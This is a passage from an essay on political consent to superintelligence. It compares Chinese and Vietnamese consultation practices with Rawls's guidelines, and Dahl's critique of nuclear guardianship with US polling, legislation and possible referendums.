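Between the draft and the final text, scholars and people in the industry argued publicly that no developer could guarantee accurate output. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment describes the wider debate, which seems to have been genuine, in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024). So the answer to the fourth question is yes, at least on this subject, because a national rule about AI changed a good deal after criticism.

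It is harder to say whose criticism mattered. The regulator issued the draft alone, but six other agencies, including the ministries responsible for science and industry, joined it in issuing the final measures. They may have wanted softer rules regardless of what the public said. The regulator did not publish the comments, say how many it had received or from whom, or explain why it had accepted some and rejected others. An official answered journalists' questions about the purpose of the measures, which was useful, but people who had sent in objections could not learn from those answers how the regulator had handled them.

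The companies won changes that made the rules cheaper and more practical to follow, but the political limits stayed the same. Output still had to reflect "core socialist values" and could not encourage people to overthrow the state.

The second example concerns AI services that imitate human personalities, such as artificial companions. The same regulator published draft rules in December 2025, again with 30 days for comments, and the rules came into force in July 2026. The draft would have made providers remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use. It would also have required a human employee to take over the conversation if a user spoke of suicide, and a guardian's consent for minors to use an emotional companion.

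These are sensible subjects for consultation, and parents and doctors have relevant experience. But an invitation to send an email is not a consultation hierarchy, because it favours companies with legal departments over lonely teenagers and nobody has to speak for those who do not write. Both drafts were also about how companies should treat their customers. In neither case was the public invited to comment on whether China should try to build AI that outperforms all humans, or on what terms it should agree with other countries to do so.

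### Subjects that matter more to the leadership

Superintelligence would be a matter of national power and survival, so consultations on subjects that rulers care about more than chatbots provide better evidence. In 2013 the Vietnamese government invited comments on a new constitution, and officials reported receiving 26 million. A group of 72 intellectuals proposed removing the article that gives the Communist Party its leading role. The Party's general secretary, Nguyen Phu Trong, called such demands a sign of political and moral decline. When the journalist Nguyen Dac Kien criticized Trong for this, Kien's newspaper dismissed him within a day. The final constitution kept the article.

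On Rawls's account, the Vietnamese government owed those intellectuals a conscientious reply. A defender of the government might say that they had gone outside the common good idea of justice, and Rawls's limits on dissent are vague enough to allow that defense. But if challenging the rulers' monopoly on power always falls outside those limits, people can safely express only the dissent that the rulers tolerate.

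China's decision to build the Three Gorges Dam is perhaps the closest parallel to a decision about a dangerous technology, because the dam was enormous, experts disagreed about its safety and it would be hard to undo. In 1985 a CPPCC investigation advised against starting it soon. In early 1989 the journalist Dai Qing published a collection of critics' views, and the government postponed the project. Up to that point, consultation had worked roughly as Rawls hoped. After the army crushed the Tiananmen protests in June, the authorities banned the book and held Dai in prison for ten months. In 1992, 1,767 deputies to the National People's Congress voted for the dam, 177 voted against and 664 abstained. This was an extraordinary protest by the congress's standards, but the dam went ahead.

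Chinese leaders sometimes give way on a national question. In November 2022 people in several cities protested against the country's strict Covid controls, and the government dropped most of the controls within two weeks. The protests may not have been decisive, because the disease was already spreading and the economy was suffering. The protesters also objected in the street, not through a consultative body, and police detained some of them.

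### The guidelines one by one

None of these governments has held a consultation on superintelligence, so we can only ask whether their present institutions would meet Rawls's six guidelines if they held one.

1. The rulers must consult all groups. China consults many, but only those that the Party recognizes. Oman's elected council, in the years Förster studied, could not discuss security at all.
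2. Every member must belong to a group. China could argue that its 34 sectors cover everyone. The Gulf monarchies can meet this guideline only by not counting most of their foreign workers as members.
3. Each body must include some of the group's own people. The CPPCC may well pass, because it includes real scientists and real members of minorities. Rawls does not say that the group has to choose them, which is a gap in his guideline as much as a point in China's favour.
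4. The rulers must weigh what they hear, and officials must justify the decision. Chinese regulators changed the generative AI measures after criticism but did not reply to the critics, so they seem to have weighed at least some of the objections without explaining themselves. No government examined here reliably gives reasoned replies on security.
5. The decision should follow the people's special priorities. The Chinese government publishes its priorities at length, in five-year plans and white papers. It would have little trouble presenting either a ban on superintelligence or permission for it as consistent with them.
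6. These priorities must fit a fair scheme of cooperation with explicit terms. Chinese law contains many explicit terms, but people who think them unfair cannot safely organize to change them.

The fourth guideline is the most important for consent, and it is hard to measure from outside. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg asks experts on each country how widely its leaders consult before important policy changes, how well they justify their positions and how they treat counterarguments. The scale for the last question runs from leaders who forbid or punish counterarguments to leaders who acknowledge and value them and often change their minds.

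The scale is a useful list of what to look for, but it does not fit the generative AI measures well, because in that case the regulator changed its position without acknowledging the arguments. A single rating for a whole country also hides the difference between Haining's juries and the treatment of Dai Qing, because an expert would have to average the two somehow.

That difference is the main obstacle to applying Rawls's idea to a real state. China's local experiments show that a government without national elections can give people a fair hearing and accept an answer it did not choose. A defender of consultation can reasonably say that the range of permitted subjects has widened before and might widen again. But Zeguo's leaders risked very little by letting residents choose between a road and a sewage plant. Nothing in these studies suggests that the same residents could have refused a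 programme the national leadership considered essential to the country's security, or even that all of them could safely have said they wanted to.

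## Whether elected governments have obtained consent to superintelligence

If the residents of Zeguo could not have refused a national security programme, a defender of consultation may reasonably ask whether voters in a democracy could. The American political scientist Robert Dahl (1915–2014) thought that voters never really had the chance to refuse nuclear weapons.

### Dahl on nuclear guardians

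Dahl, who spent most of his career explaining and defending democracy, wrote in a 1953 essay that "the political processes of democracy do not operate effectively" on atomic energy policy (excerpted in Arms Control Wonk, 2016). In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), he wrote that Americans had "turned over to a small group of people decisions of incalculable importance" (quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus, *Nuclear weapons are not only a threat to our survival*).

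Dahl calls this guardianship, rule by a minority who claim the knowledge and virtue to govern everyone else. He finds the idea in Plato, Confucius and Lenin. Political meritocrats openly defend something like it. Dahl thinks democracies have also practised it on their most serious decisions while continuing to hold elections.

Dahl argues that people can delegate decisions safely only if they understand the terms, so it isn't enough to answer that voters merely delegated these decisions, as they delegate the design of bridges. A homeowner who knows nothing about wiring can still tell an electrician what she wants and dismiss him if the lights don't work. If citizens know too little even for that, Dahl says, they have alienated their authority, meaning they have given it away.

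Even the elected president may have had little control. In *Las armas nucleares* (1985), a lecture in Chile based on the book, Dahl cites the officer who, from the Johnson administration to Carter's, looked after the briefcase from which a president would order a nuclear strike. The officer recalled that new presidents received a single memorandum about the briefcase's contents, that as far as he knew nobody told them about later changes, and that no president could open the case himself.

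Dahl also denies that experts deserve this power. Whether to risk a nuclear war to deter one is partly a moral question, and physicists and generals have no special training in moral questions. They aren't reliably better at weighing risks either. He borrows an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which a disease will kill 600 people unless someone intervenes. One programme would save 200 for certain. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. Most people prefer the first programme, but if the experimenter describes the same choice by deaths instead of lives saved, most prefer the second. Sophisticated respondents switch as often as naive ones. An adviser on superintelligence might similarly sway a president by talking about the patients it could cure or the people it could kill.

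This is a good argument against trusting guardians, but a weaker one for thinking that voters would choose well. Dahl says that a people's chance to make mistakes is also its chance to learn. That is true of most policies, but it would not help if the first mistake with superintelligence left people no chance to apply what they had learned.

With AI, the guardians would also be different people. Governments built nuclear weapons in secret. Several companies say openly that they want to build superintelligence, so voters can read about it, but they did not choose the companies' executives. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that neither good performance nor fair internal procedures can give such companies public authorization. He is writing about whether people regard power as rightful, not whether they have consented to it, but a company's safety record would not show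 consent either.

### What Americans have told pollsters

The poll published with the Statement on Superintelligence came from FLI, the think tank campaigning for the prohibition. It surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. According to FLI's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025), 64% felt that nobody should develop "superhuman AI" until it is proven safe, and only 5% supported the status quo, which FLI described as fast, unregulated development. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about two percentage points, too small to explain the gap.

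Hardin's announcement describes the 64% as wanting to wait for scientific agreement, which is easier to reach than proof. Neither version mentions public buy-in, so thezvi claims more than these descriptions support when he reports 64% agreement with the Statement. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, went further and said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted from 100% the 5% who endorsed the status quo, but some of the rest may have been unsure or wanted rapid development with more rules.

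The Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that just under two-thirds of respondents supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, yet a majority expected that someone would develop superhuman AI anyway. People who think something is coming regardless may stop objecting to it, and a government would be wrong to treat their resignation as consent.

Independent polls support the general picture of unease, but not the specific figure. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults between 7 and 16 October 2025, just after FLI's poll, and found that people saw both risks and benefits in AI. When Quinnipiac University (2026) polled Americans in March, 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% in April 2025. These results concern AI in general and its effect on employment, and someone can worry about her job without having a view on superintelligence.

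Different questions can also produce different levels of support. In 2023, 49% of respondents to the AIMS survey thought AI development was too fast, while 30% thought the pace was fine. In a poll by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, 72% preferred to slow it down and 8% to speed it up. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* treats both as evidence of support for slowing down, which seems right, but a government trying to decide whether it had strong buy-in would see 49% and 72% very differently. FLI's 64% is probably a better guide to the direction of American opinion than to its exact strength, and it is certainly not evidence that Americans have agreed to let anyone build superintelligence.

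### What elected governments have decided

President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, including some from the heads of AI companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). He issued an executive order ruling out mandatory licensing of new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. He has also set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

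On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised to police themselves through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Its reported terms cover how the companies supervise their work, not whether they should build superintelligence.

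Legislators in California and New York have passed binding laws on AI, but these too would allow a company to build superintelligence. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws.

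Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the U.S. Senate and House in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations until a new federal department had set safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Both versions were still in committee when The Standard reported on them in November.

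Democrats won both chambers in that month's midterm elections, according to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, so the bill may have better prospects in the next Congress. But the result can hardly be called a vote on superintelligence. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that in September Sanders was still complaining that candidates had "got to start talking about it now". Landes also counts about 45 local ballot measures on data centres, of which about 33 restrictive ones passed, but voters' main concerns were electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure.

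No legislature or electorate appears to have voted directly on whether to build superintelligence, though a motion in a smaller parliament could easily have gone unnoticed. The European Parliament came fairly close in March 2024, when it passed the AI Act by 523 votes to 46. The Act imposes extra duties on developers of the most powerful general models, but they do not need permission to try to build one that surpasses human abilities.

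Legislators can vote on a dangerous technology. In the early 1980s, the Nuclear Freeze campaign called for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Kennette Benedict notes that surveys found 71% of Americans in favour, and that in May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. The resolution never became law, so even a larger majority than FLI's, backed by a House vote, did not settle what the government would do.

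Congress had to fund nuclear weapons, so legislators approved the arsenal every time they passed a defence budget. A private company, by contrast, can build superintelligence without money or permission from Congress. If American law stays as it is, someone might create superintelligence without any elected official having accepted the risk on the public's behalf.

### The symmetry argument

Suppose an American president allowed a company to build superintelligence and said that voters had authorized him to decide by electing him, though they had not voted on the decision itself. Kazanistan's rulers could ask why their general system of consultation had not authorized them too. American voters know that a president will decide many questions nobody raised in the campaign, and members of Kazanistan know the same about their rulers.

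Kazanistan's rulers might even claim to have done better than the president, who asked nobody about superintelligence in particular. In the earlier example, the rulers asked all 40 groups about the superintelligence treaty and answered the objections.

Dahl gives good reasons to doubt the president's claim. In *The Pseudodemocratization of the American Presidency* (1988), he accepts that an election gives the winner legal authority and shows whom the most voters preferred, but denies that it normally shows they preferred the winner's policies. Lyndon Johnson in 1964 and Richard Nixon in 1972 both won landslides, yet no more than 21% of survey respondents gave any one of their major policies as a reason for liking them or their parties. Trump won 49.8% of the popular vote in 2024. His party's platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI but did not mention superintelligence.

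Dahl thinks winning an election gives a president the right to try to get his policies adopted "by constitutional means". A president who wanted superintelligence could therefore propose a law permitting it and try to persuade Congress to pass it, but he could not claim that his election had already settled the matter.

Van Buuren makes a similar point about nuclear weapons in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025). She accepts that democracies consent to keeping an arsenal when their legislatures approve the budget, but she does not accept that they thereby consent to any particular use. In the same way, a legislature that subsidized data centres would not have agreed to everything a company might build in them.

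A democrat who rejects the Chinese government's consent merely because nobody in China voted on superintelligence cannot accept an American president's, since Americans haven't voted on it either. This doesn't prove that consultation is enough, because she can consistently say that neither Kazanistan's rulers nor the president has the people's consent.

### What voters can still do

The democrat can point out that elections give people more than a hearing, because voters have roughly equal votes and can remove the people who decide. Opponents are also free to organize. An OpenAI researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer publicly supported the Sanders bill, whereas Dai Qing went to prison after criticizing the Three Gorges Dam. American opponents of superintelligence could campaign for a Congress that would ban it, while groups that object in Kazanistan can only ask the government for a better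 reply.

This difference is real and explains why people usually treat a decision as the voters' own even if nobody mentioned it in the campaign. If a government raises rail fares without warning, voters can elect another that lowers them. If they don't do so at the next election, they arguably accept the increase.

The reply holds only if there is time to change course. Van Buuren divides democratic control into agreement before a decision and accountability after it. Accountability is little use against a decision that might leave no voters, so democratic control would depend almost entirely on agreement beforehand. If a new president took office in January 2029 and permitted superintelligence that June, voters would not elect another Congress until November 2030, 17 months later, and by then it might be impossible to switch the system off.

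Prior agreement also requires voters to know what candidates intend. Van Buuren argues that nuclear deterrence prevents this, because even a leader who would never fire the weapons has to sound willing to. International competition over AI could have a similar effect. A candidate who privately wanted a ban might talk about winning the race in order to bargain harder with Beijing, and voters could not tell her from a rival who really wanted to win it.

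On timing, though, superintelligence should be easier to control than nuclear weapons. A government under nuclear attack might have only minutes to retaliate. But van Buuren points out that deciding to use nuclear weapons first is less urgent, and cites a 1985 American estimate of two or three days for that decision if the Soviet Union attacked Europe. Building superintelligence would presumably take months at least, because developers need data centres and long training runs. A rival's progress might create pressure to skip a vote, but the technology itself leaves enough time for one.

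### Ways to authorize this decision

One option is a statute such as the Sanders bill. If Congress passed it, Landes notes, only another act of Congress could lift the ban. The bill's supporters want to stop superintelligence for good, but their law would also mean that nobody could legally build it until legislators voted to allow it, and citizens would know how their own representatives voted.

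A statute would still not give Americans an equal say. Each state has two senators, so the 25 least populous states, with about a sixth of the population, elect half the Senate. A statute might also pass soon after an election in which nobody had discussed it. Sweden's parliament must vote twice to amend the constitution, with a general election in between. Under a similar rule, a statute permitting superintelligence would not take effect until voters had had a chance to replace the legislators who supported it.

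A referendum would put the question to voters directly. In November 1978 Austrians voted on whether to start up a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and 50.5% said no. The station never opened, so the public was able to refuse it even after the government had spent the money. The US Constitution does not provide for a national referendum, so Americans would need a constitutional amendment or an advisory vote that Congress promised to respect.

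The organizers would also have to decide what counts as strong buy-in. If 60% of eligible voters took part and 55% of those said yes, only 33% of the electorate would have approved. That result would not be enough to change Denmark's constitution, which requires a majority that includes at least 40% of all eligible voters. A sensible ballot would also describe what the government proposed to permit, under whose control and with what safeguards, because a vote for "superintelligence" alone would let the government decide nearly all of those terms itself.

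A citizens' assembly could help voters who lack the time to study such a proposal. Dahl suggested in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) that about a thousand randomly chosen citizens might study an issue for up to a year and announce their conclusions. This would partly answer his worry that people know too little to delegate safely. But other citizens would not have chosen the assembly's members and could not remove them, so an assembly that decided the matter alone would be a new body of guardians, though a more representative one. If it only advised the government, it would be another form of consultation.

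Ireland is an example of how a citizens' assembly can lead to a referendum. In 2016 and 2017, 99 randomly chosen citizens heard evidence on abortion and recommended changing the constitution. Parliament then put an amendment to a referendum in May 2018, and 66.4% of voters approved it. In British Columbia, an assembly of about 160 citizens proposed a new voting system. In 2005, 57.7% of voters supported it, but it failed because the government had set a 60% threshold in advance. A government that wanted to claim strong public buy-in for superintelligence would also need to set its threshold before the vote, since it could otherwise call almost any majority strong once it knew the result.
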